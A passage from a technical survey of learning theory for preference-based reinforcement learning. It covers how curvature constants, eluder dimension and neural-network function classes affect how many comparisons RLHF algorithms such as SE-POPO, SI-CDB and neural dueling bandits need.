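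Zhan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Even if the data cover each step of the best policy well, more comparisons may never reduce the learner's error. Covering whole trajectories is much harder. If, at each of ten steps, the best policy's choice is twice as common under that policy as in the data, the whole trajectory can be 1,024 times as common. For language models, covering each step is the same as covering whole responses, because the state before the last word already contains the rest of the response.

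Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, ask how much this costs a learner that chooses its own trajectories. Their algorithm returns a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best after a number of episodes of order

$$\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,d\,H^3}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $d$ is the logarithm of the covering numbers, up to logarithmic factors, and $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is coverability for single steps. This is only about $H$ times as many as a comparable algorithm needs with a reward at every step. The result holds for a score per trajectory and, with different constants, for Bradley-Terry comparisons. It assumes that the classes contain the true reward and the best policy's action values, and that they are complete. If transitions are deterministic, as in text generation, a simpler algorithm for trajectory scores doesn't need completeness.

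The algorithm fits rewards and action values together, favouring combinations with a high predicted value. Chen and colleagues show that if the learner instead fits a reward model first and then explores optimistically with it, no number of episodes is enough in the worst case. If the reward model is wrong, the learner may keep exploring places where it gets no information about the error.

They also prove that learning from outcomes alone can take exponentially more episodes than learning from a reward at each step. Their examples have two steps, known transitions and rewards that are generalised linear in $d$ features. A learner that observes the reward at each step needs about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Any algorithm that observes only the total reward needs a number of episodes exponential in $d$ to come within 0.1 of the best policy with probability at least $3/4$. Coverability must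 also be exponential in $d$ in these examples, because otherwise the upper bound would contradict this lower bound.

The difficulty is equivalent to a bandit problem in which the reward is flat for most actions and rises only near an unknown direction. With 1,000 features, the probability that a random direction has a cosine above $\tfrac12$ with the unknown one is below $10^{-54}$, so the learner almost never gets any information about it. The rewards at two steps can each reveal the direction and still add up to a flat total, if one rises where the other falls. Linear rewards avoid this problem because their sum is linear in the summed features and stays flat only in directions that don't affect the total.

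## How much do large reward differences cost?

Even when rewards are exactly linear, the curvature constant $\gamma$ can dominate a bound. The error bound in the lemma for fixed data has a factor of $1/\gamma$, so the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows like $1/\gamma^2$.

The constant depends on $LB$, where $L$ is the maximum length of a feature vector and $B$ is the maximum length of the weight vector. The table gives the inverse of the constant twice, first as printed in Zhu and colleagues' lemma and then with the exponent corrected to $2LB$. Their theorem on rankings split into pairs also has the exponent $2LB$.

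| $LB$ | $1/\gamma$ as printed | $1/\gamma$ with $2LB$ | $1/\gamma^2$ with $2LB$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 9.5 | 91 |
| 5 | 150 | 22,000 | $4.9\times10^8$ |
| 10 | 22,000 | $4.9\times10^8$ | $2.4\times10^{17}$ |

Their theorem for the full likelihood of a ranking uses $\gamma=e^{-4LB}$, which already gives $1/\gamma=4.9\times10^8$ at $LB=5$.

With 50 features and $\delta=0.05$, the lemma guarantees an error below 1 (measured by $\Sigma$) after about 7,300 comparisons if $LB=1$. If $LB=5$, the same guarantee requires 39 billion comparisons. Rewards five times as large might justify accepting an error five times as large, but guaranteeing that would still require 1.6 billion.

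### Why a near-certain comparison reveals little

If two responses differ in reward by 10, the better one loses about once in 22,000 comparisons. Until it loses, the labels fit a difference of 10, 15 or 1,000 almost equally well. For a large difference $u$, the better response loses about once in $1/\sigma'(u)$ comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues call this effect saturation. The better response wins all of 1,000 comparisons with probability 72% if the reward difference is 8 and 99% if it is 12, so an unbroken run of wins hardly helps the learner tell which difference is correct. Ten comparisons are enough to distinguish a difference of 0 from one of 4 with about 99% accuracy.

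*Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the inverse slope is about 4 for nearly equal options, and concludes that an algorithm should move gradually towards close comparisons. A learner can also use close comparisons to measure a large difference. To estimate a difference of 10 directly, it needs to observe the rare comparisons in which the lower-reward response wins. If intermediate responses spaced 2 apart are available, it can instead estimate five smaller differences and add them up, which takes about one-ninetieth as many comparisons for the same standard error.

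A learner looking for the best response has to know that a poor response is poor, but it rarely needs to measure how large the reward difference is. MaxInP's rule for choosing pairs doesn't use this, because it depends only on how uncertain the feature difference is, not on the slope of the link function.

### The constant in general function classes

A general function class doesn't remove the problem. In the regret bound for PbOP, the eluder dimension replaces the number of features. For preference probabilities that are an increasing function of a linear score, Chen and colleagues bound this dimension by order

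$$d\,r^2\log(\cdot),\qquad r=\frac{\text{largest slope of the link}}{\text{smallest slope of the link}}.$$

For the logistic link, $r=1/(4\gamma)$. With reward differences of up to 10, $r$ is about 5,500 and $r^2$ about 30 million. Regret grows with the square root of the eluder dimension, so a factor of $r^2$ in the dimension multiplies regret by $r$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the preference term with 50 features takes about 76 billion episodes to fall below 1 per episode.

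The factor $r^2$ is an upper bound, so it could be an artefact of the proof. Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, show that some exponential growth is real. They study a learner that picks one option per round and observes a cost between 0 and 1, with the average cost given by the logistic function of a linear score. Their version of the eluder dimension measures a candidate's error by its expected excess log loss, meaning how much worse it predicts the labels than the truth does. For features of length at most 1 and weights of length at most $B\ge4$, the dimension can be at least

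$$\frac{d-1}{4b}\,e^{b/4300},\qquad b=\min\{\lfloor B\rfloor,\,d-1\}.$$

The construction resembles the earlier class in which exactly one response is good. The true weights give every option a score of $-B/2$. For each option, there is also a candidate weight vector that raises its score to 0 and leaves the others near $-B/2$. The options' features overlap slightly, so the learner can get some information about the others by trying one. But the logistic curve is so flat at $-B/2$ that this overlap barely affects the labels, and the learner has to try the options one at a time. The number of such options can grow exponentially with the dimension.

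With the constant 4,300, the exponential factor reaches $e$ only when $B$ is at least 4,300 and there are more than 4,300 features. The constant is so large because the formula has to hold for $B$ as small as 4. Bakhtiari and colleagues' more general theorem gives an exponent close to $B/40$ when $B$ is large and there are enough features. With $B=1{,}000$ and 1,001 features, the dimension is at least 15 billion. But the lower bound exceeds $d$ only when $B$ is about 250 or more, so it doesn't show that the dimension is large when $B=10$.

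### Counting only small surprises

Bakhtiari and colleagues avoid the exponential factor in the main term of their bound by splitting the rounds into two groups. The localised eluder dimension counts only surprises below a chosen size. If that size is at most $\gamma/4$, the dimension is at most of order $d\log(1+B^2/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest surprise counted.

The proof shows the class is almost linear at this scale. If the excess loss is at most $\gamma/4$, the candidate's score for an option is within 1 of the true score. Over an interval of length 1, the slope of the logistic curve changes by a factor of at most $e$. The learner's problem is therefore close to a linear one in which each feature vector is multiplied by the square root of the slope at the true score. The determinant argument behind the elliptical potential lemma then gives the factor $d$.

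Rounds with larger surprises still add to the regret. Their number can be exponential in $B$, but it grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds $n$. If $\eta^\star$ is the average cost of the best option, regret is of order

$$d\sqrt{B\,n\,\eta^\star}+d^2B^2e^B,$$

up to logarithms. The bound improves when the best option costs little, and $e^B$ no longer multiplies $\sqrt n$. The second term is enormous, however. With 50 features, $B=10$, a million rounds and the unspecified constant set to 1, the full expression for it exceeds 40 trillion, although the learner can't lose more than a million.

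This is a corrected result. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) found in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* that, for generalised linear models, the extra term in the 2025 version grew linearly with the number of rounds, which made the bound vacuous. Bakhtiari and colleagues have since revised a definition and the proofs, and they thank Abeille for pointing out a serious error.

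### From costs to comparisons

Both results about the dimension also hold for linear rewards with Bradley-Terry labels. The upper bound follows from treating a pair of responses as one option whose features are the difference between the two feature vectors. The scores range up to $2LB$, so $2LB$ replaces $B$ in the bound. The lower bound follows from adding a response whose features are all zero, because comparing every other response with it reproduces the construction exactly.

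The regret argument for costs doesn't apply to comparisons. When the learner observes costs, it observes the quantity it is trying to reduce, so an accurate prediction for the chosen option limits its loss. A learner that observes comparisons sees only which option wins, but its loss is measured in reward, and converting an error in win probability into an error in reward requires dividing by the slope. A small $\eta^\star$ also no longer helps, because when two excellent responses are compared, each wins about half the time.

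Zhang and colleagues solve the conversion problem by choosing the pair differently. Their algorithm, SI-CDB, fits a reward $r_1$ by maximum likelihood and shows the response $a$ that is best under it. It then searches over all responses $b$ and all rewards $r$ in the confidence set for the combination that maximises

$$2r(x,b)-r_1(x,b)-2r(x,a).$$

The maximum favours a $b$ that has a high estimated reward and that some plausible reward $r_2$ rates much higher relative to $a$ than $r_1$ does. Write $\Delta_r=r(x,a)-r(x,b)$. The best response and the true reward are among the combinations searched, so the chosen combination scores at least as high as they do. Rearranging this inequality gives

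$$2r^\star(x,a^\star)-r^\star(x,a)-r^\star(x,b)\ \le\ 2\,|\Delta_{r_2}-\Delta_{r^\star}|+|\Delta_{r_1}-\Delta_{r^\star}|.$$

The loss therefore depends only on errors about the pair that the learner actually shows.

This also keeps the learner away from the flat part of the curve. If both errors are at most 1, the left side is at most 3, so each response's reward is within 3 of the best and the two rewards differ by at most 3. The inverse slope is then at most about 22, whatever the range of rewards. The number of rounds with larger errors may be exponential in the reward range, but it again grows only logarithmically with $T$. The term that grows like $\sqrt T$ is polynomial in the range.

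Ben Yahmed and colleagues reach a similar result with GINOP, an algorithm that chooses both responses at once. It maximises the sum of their estimated rewards plus the uncertainty about their difference. This uncertainty is zero for two identical responses, so the algorithm initially tends to choose different ones. Their analysis uses a locally sensitive eluder dimension, which accounts for the slope of the logistic curve. The leading term of the regret bound uses the slope at the best choice, and $1/\gamma$ multiplies only a lower-order term. For linear rewards, their dimension adds no further dependence on $\gamma$. They conclude that learning from comparisons is as statistically efficient as observing rewards directly.

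That conclusion applies to long runs. Even with rewards between $-5$ and 5, $1/\gamma$ is above 22,000, so the lower-order term can dominate for many rounds. Both algorithms must also search the whole confidence set in every round, as PbOP does.

### Replacing the opponent

The guarantee for XPO contains the factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward difference, so the number of comparisons it requires grows like $e^{4R_{\max}}$. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes the exponential factor from the whole bound under stronger assumptions.

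They trace the problem to the response used for comparison. XPO and several other methods compare each new response with one from the reference policy. Once the new policy is much better than the reference, its responses are preferred nearly every time, and the labels no longer help improve it.

SE-POPO runs in about $R_{\max}$ stages, each with a fixed opponent policy. The first opponent is the reference policy, and each later opponent is the policy produced by the previous stage. In each round, the learner compares a response from its current policy with one from the opponent, then refits the policy with the DPO loss and an exploration bonus. The bonus is the policy's predicted win rate against the opponent, whereas XPO's bonus is based on predicted reward.

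Within a stage, the analysis measures loss in win probability, so it never divides by the slope. The learner needs to convert to reward only at the end. If a response $y$ is at most 1 better than the opponent's response $y'$, then

$$r^\star(y^\star)-r^\star(y)\ \le\ 20R_{\max}\big[P(y^\star\text{ beats }y')-P(y\text{ beats }y')\big],$$

where $y^\star$ is the best response. The condition holds when the opponent is itself within 1 of the best, and the earlier stages are there to find such an opponent.

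Suppose the first opponent's response has a reward 10 below that of the best response, so the best response would almost always beat it. If the learner finds a response whose win rate is within 0.05 of the best one's, that response wins about 95% of the time, so its reward is about 2.9 higher than the opponent's. Making that response the new opponent and repeating the process brings the learner's reward up to the best one's in a few stages. If the opponent never changed, the learner would eventually have to distinguish responses with rewards 9 and 10 higher than the opponent's, whose win rates differ by only 0.00008.

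With probability at least $1-\delta$, SE-POPO returns a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best after a number of comparisons of order

$$\frac{d\,R_{\max}^7\log(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithms, where $N$ is the number of candidate rewards. The error of the final policy grows like $R_{\max}^3$, so each stage needs a number of comparisons proportional to $R_{\max}^6$, and the number of stages supplies the seventh factor. For $R_{\max}=10$, $R_{\max}^7$ is 10 million, while $e^{4R_{\max}}$ is $2.4\times10^{17}$. The bound is still large. With $d=50$, a million candidates, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, it is about 840 billion comparisons.

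The theorem requires the Bradley-Terry model, a class that contains the true reward, and a reference policy that isn't too far from the best policy in KL divergence. It also assumes that every candidate's win probabilities are linear in $d$ known features of the prompt and the two responses. A linear reward generally doesn't satisfy this last assumption, because its win probabilities follow a logistic curve. When the feature differences vary continuously, no finite set of fixed features makes that curve linear for every weight vector.

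An extension to general classes replaces $d$ with a coefficient that is similar to the eluder dimension and is computed from win probabilities. Bakhtiari and colleagues' construction, adapted to pairs, makes this coefficient grow exponentially with the reward range, though at a slow rate, so the bound is polynomial in $R_{\max}$ only for problems where the coefficient stays moderate.

The guarantee also covers only the policy that SE-POPO returns, so the learner may lose a lot of reward in the early stages, when it still shows responses from poor opponents. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) bounds the regret over all rounds, with polynomial dependence on the other parameters under an extra assumption. This bound grows as $T^{(\kappa+1)/(\kappa+2)}$, where $\kappa$ is the strength of the KL penalty. That is $T^{2/3}$ when $\kappa=1$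 and about $T^{0.52}$ when $\kappa=0.1$. The paper conjectures that in RLHF, removing the exponential dependence requires regret that grows faster than $\sqrt T$. SI-CDB and GINOP don't contradict the conjecture, because their bounds keep an exponential factor in the lower-order term.

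## Do the general guarantees cover neural networks?

A neural network with a fixed architecture defines a function class, so theorems about general classes apply to it in principle. How useful their guarantees are depends on the size of the class's eluder dimension or covering number. When the learner chooses the comparisons, even a single neuron can make the eluder dimension exponential in the neuron's number of inputs. Proofs for very wide networks avoid this problem by showing that training hardly changes the features, which makes the problem linear. Theorems for fixed data cover networks whose features change during training, but their error bounds can shrink extremely slowly as data is added.

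### One neuron, millions of surprises

Many networks use the ReLU function, $\max(z,0)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Dong, Yang and Ma (2022), in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, study a reward that comes from one such neuron:

$$r(a)=\max\big(\langle\theta,a\rangle-1+\varepsilon,\ 0\big).$$

Each option $a$ is a vector of $d$ numbers with length at most 1, and $\theta$ is an unknown vector of length 1. The reward is $\varepsilon$ when $a=\theta$, and zero unless $a$ points in nearly the same direction as $\theta$.

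Suppose $\varepsilon=0.1$ and the learner sees rewards directly, without noise. An option of length 1 has zero reward unless its cosine with $\theta$ exceeds 0.9. With 20 inputs, about one in 72 million directions meets this condition. Each failed try rules out only that share of the possible directions for $\theta$, so if $\theta$ is random, the learner needs at least 36 million tries for an even chance of finding a nonzero reward. With 50 inputs, the share is about one in $7\times10^{18}$. If the reward were linear in the same 20 inputs, 20 well-chosen tries would determine it exactly.

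This class is like the earlier one in which exactly one response is good, but with directions in place of responses. We can bound its eluder dimension from below by picking options one at a time so that the cosine between any two is at most 0.9. At least 72 million such options fit on the sphere. Even if every earlier option had zero reward, the neuron could still respond to the next one. The eluder dimension is therefore at least 72 million at any precision below 0.1.

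For general $\varepsilon$, Dong and colleagues state a lower bound of order $\varepsilon^{-(d-1)}$ on the eluder dimension and $\varepsilon^{-(d-2)}$ on the number of tries. Their proof spaces the directions $\varepsilon$ apart, but neurons whose directions are that close respond to some of the same options. Preventing this overlap requires a spacing of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, which gives a bound of about $\varepsilon^{-(d-1)/2}$ for both quantities, still exponential in $d$.

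Learning from comparisons is at least as hard as learning from exact rewards, because a learner that sees exact rewards can try both options and generate the Bradley-Terry label itself. The learner in the example therefore needs at least 18 million comparisons for a 50% chance that any of them includes a rewarding option. The labels are also nearly uninformative, since the best option beats a worthless one only 52.5% of the time.

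Adding functions to a class can't lower its eluder dimension, so any network class that can represent this neuron has an eluder dimension at least as large, however many layers it has. Dong and colleagues point out that a few leaky ReLUs, which keep a small slope below zero, can reproduce an ordinary ReLU, so two-layer leaky ReLU networks have the same problem.

### Eluder dimension and rank

The neuron has only $d+1$ parameters, counting the bias, but its eluder dimension is large. This is because the ReLU is flat below zero, so a learner in that region gets no information about which direction to move.

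Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, make this precise with a generalised rank. For a given activation function $\sigma$, the rank of a class is the smallest number of features for which every function in the class has the form

$$f(x)=\sigma\big(\langle w_f,\phi(x)\rangle\big),$$

with feature vectors of length at most 1 and weight vectors of length at most $R$. The earlier bound on the eluder dimension of generalised linear classes contains the squared ratio of the largest slope to the smallest. A ReLU's smallest slope is zero, so the bound is infinite. Li and colleagues show that the bound has to fail in this case, because the class of single ReLU neurons has rank at most $d+1$ but an eluder dimension of at least $(R/4\varepsilon)^{d/2}$. They proved this independently of Dong and colleagues, using the wider spacing.

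A class of functions can have a small eluder dimension without being a generalised linear model with few features. One example is the class of functions that take $d$ entries, each $1$ or $-1$, and multiply together the entries in some subset. Its eluder dimension is at most $d$, but its rank, the number of features a generalised linear model needs to represent it, is at least $2^{d/2}-1$ for any activation function that never decreases and has a bounded slope. For $d=100$, that means at least about $10^{15}$ features.

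The class is easy to explore because its functions are linear in arithmetic modulo 2. Once the learner knows a function's values on some inputs, it can work out the value on every combination of them, and at most $d$ inputs can be independent. Theorems based on the eluder dimension therefore cover some classes that the linear theory can't describe compactly, although the functions in this example are still linear modulo 2.

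For functions with two values, Li and colleagues identify two patterns behind every large eluder dimension. In the first, each candidate function differs from the truth on a single input, as in the class with one good response. In the second, the inputs are ordered, and each candidate differs from the truth on every input from some point onwards. If neither pattern occurs with more than $s$ inputs, the eluder dimension is at most $4^s$. The ReLU neuron produces the first pattern on exponentially many inputs.

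### Optimism when the truth is linear

A large eluder dimension describes the worst function in a class, and real preferences may be much simpler. But an optimistic learner can pay for the complexity of the class even if the true reward is linear. Dong and colleagues consider candidate rewards of the form

$$r(a)=\frac1{64}\langle\theta_1,a\rangle+\alpha\max\Big(\langle\theta_2,a\rangle-\frac{31}{32},\ 0\Big),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1,$$

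which a two-layer network can represent. In their example the true $\alpha$ is zero, so the best option has a reward of at most $1/64$. In a region that the learner hasn't tried, however, the ReLU term could add up to $1/32$. Many untried regions therefore look better than the best option found so far. The learner tries them one after another, and each try eliminates only an exponentially small share of the candidates. The number of tries grows at least like $2^d$. If the learner knew that $\alpha$ was zero, it would need only $d$.

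Dong and colleagues aim only for an approximate local maximum, meaning an option that small changes can hardly improve. Their algorithm, ViOlin, trains the model to predict the reward, along with its gradient and curvature near the last option, and then moves to the option with the highest predicted reward. For two-layer networks, the total shortfall relative to an approximate local maximum grows like $T^{3/4}$, with no factor for the number of inputs.

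This guarantee doesn't transfer to preference learning with text. The theorem requires exact rewards and options that vary continuously, but comparisons are noisy and a response can't change by an arbitrarily small amount. Dong and colleagues also prove that with noisy rewards, finding even a local maximum can take a number of tries proportional to the number of inputs.

### A ReLU network with a square-root bound

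Some ReLU networks do allow regret of order $\sqrt T$. Xu, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits with ReLU Neural Networks*, assume that the reward is

$$r(a)=\sum_{i=1}^k\max\big(\langle\theta_i,a\rangle,0\big)$$

for options on the unit sphere, and that the learner sees it as a noisy number. Each $\theta_i$ has length 1, and no two of them point in nearly the same or nearly opposite directions. The neurons have no bias, and the network adds their outputs with equal weight.

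These assumptions exclude Dong and colleagues' construction. Without a bias, each neuron responds to half of all options instead of one in 72 million, so trying random options soon provides some information about it. The fixed length ensures that every neuron is strong enough to detect, and the separation prevents the learner from confusing two neurons.

The learner first explores at random to estimate the direction of each neuron. Once the estimates are accurate enough, they show which neurons are active for a given option $a$. The reward is then linear in known features, with one copy of $a$ for each active neuron and zeros for each inactive one. The estimates may have the wrong sign, so Xu and colleagues add a second set of features that corrects any reversed neuron. An ordinary linear bandit algorithm can then learn the weights of these $2kd$ features.

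This fails near a neuron's boundary, where a small error in its direction switches it on or off. Xu and colleagues prove that the best option is always at some positive distance $\nu$ from every boundary, using the fact that all the output weights equal 1. If the learner knows $\nu$, regret is of order

$$k^{14}d^3\max\big(\nu^{-8},d^4\big)+kd\sqrt T,$$

up to logarithms. With two neurons and five inputs, the first term is at least 1.3 billion. The learner can't lose more than 4 per round, so the bound guarantees nothing for about the first 320 million rounds. A second algorithm doesn't need to know $\nu$. It tries smaller and smaller guesses, which adds a term that grows like $T^{1/4}$.

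In their simulations, 20 rounds of random exploration were enough. Over 1,000 rounds, with 1,000 random options in each, their algorithm had lower regret than a linear bandit algorithm and three versions of NeuralUCB, an earlier algorithm that trains a network by gradient descent. One of those versions had the same structure as the true reward.

The features here are learned from data, unlike in the standard linear theory. But the learner stops changing them before the linear algorithm starts, and the method works only because the network has one layer of a known form. Xu and colleagues leave deeper networks to future work.

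### Tangent features

Another way to turn a network into a linear model is to make it very wide. Let $h(x;\theta)$ be the network's output for a prompt and response $x$, and let $\theta_0$ be its random initial weights. If training changes the weights only slightly, then

$$h(x;\theta)\approx h(x;\theta_0)+\langle g(x),\theta-\theta_0\rangle,\qquad g(x)=\nabla_\theta h(x;\theta_0).$$

The right side is linear in the change in the weights. The entries of $g(x)$ are the tangent features of $x$, one for each weight in the network. The learner can compute them before it receives any comparisons, so they form a known, fixed feature map.

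The earlier network with two weights shows why width helps. Take $m$ copies of it, let every weight start at $1$ or $-1$, and define the reward as

$$\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^m u_iv_i$$

times a single feature. To change the multiplier by 1 in the linear approximation, each weight has to move by only $1/(2\sqrt m)$. The approximation then misses at most $1/(4\sqrt m)$ of the true change. With 100 copies, each weight moves by 0.05 and the error is at most 0.025. With 10,000 copies, both numbers are ten times smaller. A wide network can therefore fit new data while its features stay almost the same.

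In the tangent features of a ReLU layer, each neuron that is active at initialisation contributes a scaled copy of the input, and each inactive neuron contributes zeros. *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2024) uses a two-layer ReLU network to learn from comparisons of trajectories, and trains only the first layer. A trajectory's features are the sum of its steps' features, as in the linear case. The paper also assumes that the true reward belongs to a class built from randomly initialised ReLU neurons. Its random initial weights determine which neurons count as active, whereas Xu and colleagues' algorithm uses data for this.

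### Neural dueling bandits

Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, apply tangent features to the contextual dueling bandit. In each round, the learner trains a ReLU network on all past comparisons, using the logistic loss and a penalty for moving away from the initial weights. It shows the response $x_1$ with the highest predicted reward, and pairs it with the response $x$ that maximises

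$$h(x;\theta_t)+\nu\,\Big\|\tfrac1{\sqrt m}\big(g(x)-g(x_1)\big)\Big\|_{V^{-1}},$$

where $m$ is the width of the network, $\nu$ sets the size of the bonus, and $V$ sums the outer products of past differences in tangent features, as in the linear algorithm. A second version replaces the bonus with random draws of the same width.

The network supplies the prediction, but the exploration bonus is the one from linear dueling bandits with $g$ in place of $\phi$. In the proof, Verma and colleagues first show that the trained network stays close to its linear approximation. They then build a confidence ellipsoid for the linear model and add up the bonuses with a determinant argument. Regret is of order

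$$\Big(\frac{\sqrt{\tilde d}}\gamma+B\sqrt{\frac\lambda\gamma}\Big)\sqrt{\tilde d\,T},$$

where $\gamma$ is again the curvature constant, $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty, and $\tilde d$ the effective dimension. With the other constants fixed, this is the linear rate with $\tilde d$ in place of $d$.

The constant $B$ measures how far the weights would have to move for the tangent features to reproduce the true reward. Verma and colleagues assume that, in a very wide network, the matrix of inner products between the options' tangent features is invertible. Some weight vector then fits the true reward on every option that appears, so realizability is easy to satisfy. But a complicated reward needs a large $B$, and the bound has the form $\sqrt T$ only if $B$ stays bounded as more options appear.

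### Effective dimension

A network has far too many weights for the number of tangent features to be a useful measure of difficulty. The effective dimension counts only directions in which the options differ noticeably. Let $\mu_1,\mu_2,\dots$ be the eigenvalues of the feature-difference matrix, summed over all pairs of available responses in all rounds and divided by $m$. Then

$$\tilde d=\sum_k\log\Big(1+\frac{\gamma\mu_k}\lambda\Big).$$

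A direction with a small eigenvalue adds almost nothing to $\tilde d$, and one with a large eigenvalue adds only about the logarithm of its term $\gamma\mu_k/\lambda$. Suppose these terms add up to a million. If 50 directions share this total equally, $\tilde d$ is about 495, even if the network has billions of weights. If a million directions share it equally, $\tilde d$ is about 693,000, and after a million rounds $\tilde d\sqrt T$ is about 693 million, which makes the bound useless.

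Regret grows more slowly than $T$ only if $\tilde d$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$. Verma and colleagues assume that it does, and compare this assumption with Bengs and colleagues' assumption that comparisons cover every direction. Because $\tilde d$ includes every pair of responses, they expect it to be larger than the effective dimension in neural bandits with numerical rewards.

Xu and colleagues criticise this kind of assumption, arguing that a small effective dimension means the data lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, where the problem is already nearly linear. Without such an assumption, the best upper bound they report for a closely related quantity is of order $T^{(d-1)/d}$, even for a one-layer ReLU network with $d$ inputs. Multiplied by $\sqrt T$, this exceeds $T$ whenever $d > 2$.

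The paper also cites a modified algorithm for numerical rewards with regret of order $T^{(2d-1)/(2d)}$. With 20 inputs ($d = 20$), the average regret per round falls like $T^{-1/40}$, so halving it takes about a trillion times as many rounds. These are upper bounds, and real prompts and responses may vary in far fewer directions, but a developer would have to measure the eigenvalues to find out.

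### How wide is wide enough?

The width that the proof requires follows from its approximation error. Verma and colleagues bound the gap between the network and its linear approximation by order

$$m^{-1/6}\,t^{4/3}$$

in round $t$, leaving out logarithms and factors for depth and regularisation. They need this error to be of order $1/T$, so that it adds only a constant over $T$ rounds. Solving $m^{-1/6}T^{4/3}=1/T$ gives $m=T^{14}$. Oh, Park and Paik (2025), in *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration*, report the same requirement and reduce it to $T^6$.

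For 1,000 comparisons, this lowers the width from $10^{42}$ to $10^{18}$ neurons per layer, ignoring constants and logarithms. Two adjacent layers of that width have $10^{36}$ connections between them, whereas LLaMA 7B has about seven billion weights in total.

Oh and colleagues use shallow exploration. They train the whole network, but calculate the bonus only from the outputs of its last hidden layer, which they limit to $d$ numbers. The learner then inverts a $d\times d$ matrix instead of one with a row for every weight. They report that their method runs about 28 times faster than one that uses all the gradients.

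This is closer to the last-layer reading of a language model, and the features do change during training. Each round adds a feature difference to the matrix as the network computed it at that time, so the entries from different rounds don't mean quite the same thing. Oh and colleagues account for this with a bias term. If the learner ignores differences in label variance, regret is of order

$$d\sqrt T+\frac{T\,d^3}{m^{1/6}}\,\rho^{4/3},$$

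where $\rho$ measures the distance between the true reward and the network's predictions. They assume that $\rho$ stays bounded. At $m=T^6$, the second term is then about $d^3$.

A width of $T^3$ would already bring that term down to order $\sqrt T$, and it is enough for similar algorithms with numerical rewards. Those algorithms have a formula for the last layer's weights, which makes their length easy to bound. Logistic regression has no such formula, so Oh and colleagues start with a loose bound on the length, use it to prove a tighter one, and substitute that back into the argument. The second step needs the greater width.

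The theorem also requires the step size for gradient descent to be at most of order $1/(mT^6)$, before further factors that make it smaller. For 1,000 rounds and a width of $10^{18}$, that is $10^{-36}$. The features can change, but the proof relies on the effect of those changes being small, so it doesn't show that learning new features helps.

### Experiments with narrow networks

Neural dueling bandits work well in simulations with networks much narrower than the theorems require. Verma and colleagues used two hidden layers of width 50 and two artificial reward functions, $10\langle w,x\rangle^2$ and $\cos(3\langle w,x\rangle)$, with five inputs and five responses per round. Over 20 repetitions, both their algorithms had lower average regret than three linear algorithms, including CoLSTIM.

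The squared reward is linear in the 15 squares and pairwise products of the inputs. A linear learner with those features could represent this reward exactly, so the linear algorithms failed because they had the wrong features. The experiments also used a different algorithm from the one in the theorem. Verma and colleagues recalculated the gradients at the current weights in every round, so the features in the bonus changed as the network learned.

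Oh and colleagues used networks of width 100 and a learning rate of $10^{-3}$. On three artificial rewards, again with five inputs and five responses, their algorithms had lower regret than CoLSTIM, the variance-aware linear algorithm VACDB, and the algorithms of Verma and colleagues. Average regret per round also kept falling in runs of 10,000 rounds with 100 inputs, or with networks of width 500 and 1,000. For runs of that length, the theorem requires a width of about $10^{24}$.

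In one version of the algorithm, weighting comparisons by their estimated variance reduced average regret after 200 rounds from 0.199 to 0.017 on a data set with deterministic preferences. Such preferences are the most favourable case for this weighting, but they cannot occur under the Bradley-Terry model with bounded rewards.

These results are good evidence that a network can guide the choice of comparisons on small problems. They aren't evidence that the linear approximation explains why this works, because networks this narrow, trained with steps this large, can change their features substantially.

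### Trained features and fixed data

With fixed data, the theorems don't need a small eluder dimension. Zhan and colleagues' guarantee applies even when every weight in a network can change, but it depends on the covering number, whose logarithm grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. If each of seven billion weights adds 1 to that logarithm, the coverage coefficient is 1, and $\gamma=0.197$, the bound falls below 1 only after about 180 billion comparisons. The guarantee also requires realizability.

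*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) replaces that last condition with smoothness. It describes each prompt by $d$ numbers between 0 and 1 and assumes a finite set of responses, each with a reward that is a smooth function of those numbers. The smoothness $\beta$ is roughly the number of bounded derivatives the function has. The learner fits all the weights of a deep ReLU network by maximum likelihood and picks the response with the highest estimated reward.

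A larger network can approximate the true reward more closely, but it also fits more of the noise. By letting the network grow with the number of comparisons $N$, Luo and colleagues bound the average squared error of the reward by order

$$N^{-\beta/(d+2\beta)},$$

up to logarithms. The comparisons must link all the responses well, as in the network of compared items that Shah and colleagues studied.

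An error in the reward matters only if it changes which response looks best. Luo and colleagues therefore add a margin condition, which limits how often the best response $a^\star$ is nearly tied with another response $a'$:

$$\Pr_x\Big[P(a^\star\text{ beats }a'\mid x)-\tfrac12\le t\Big]\ \le\ c\,t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}.$$

If $\alpha=\tfrac12$, the best response's chance of winning is below 51% on at most about 1% of prompts, times the constant $c$. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, near-ties disappear. The suboptimality is then of order

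$$N^{-\beta/[(d+2\beta)(3-2\alpha)]}.$$

The table gives the rates for $\beta=2$ and $d=20$.

| Assumption | Suboptimality bound | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear reward, good coverage | $N^{-1/2}$ | 4 times as much |
| Smooth reward, $\alpha$ close to 1 | $N^{-1/12}$ | 4,096 times |
| Smooth reward, $\alpha=\tfrac12$ | $N^{-1/24}$ | 17 million times |
| Smooth reward, no margin condition | $N^{-1/36}$ | 69 billion times |

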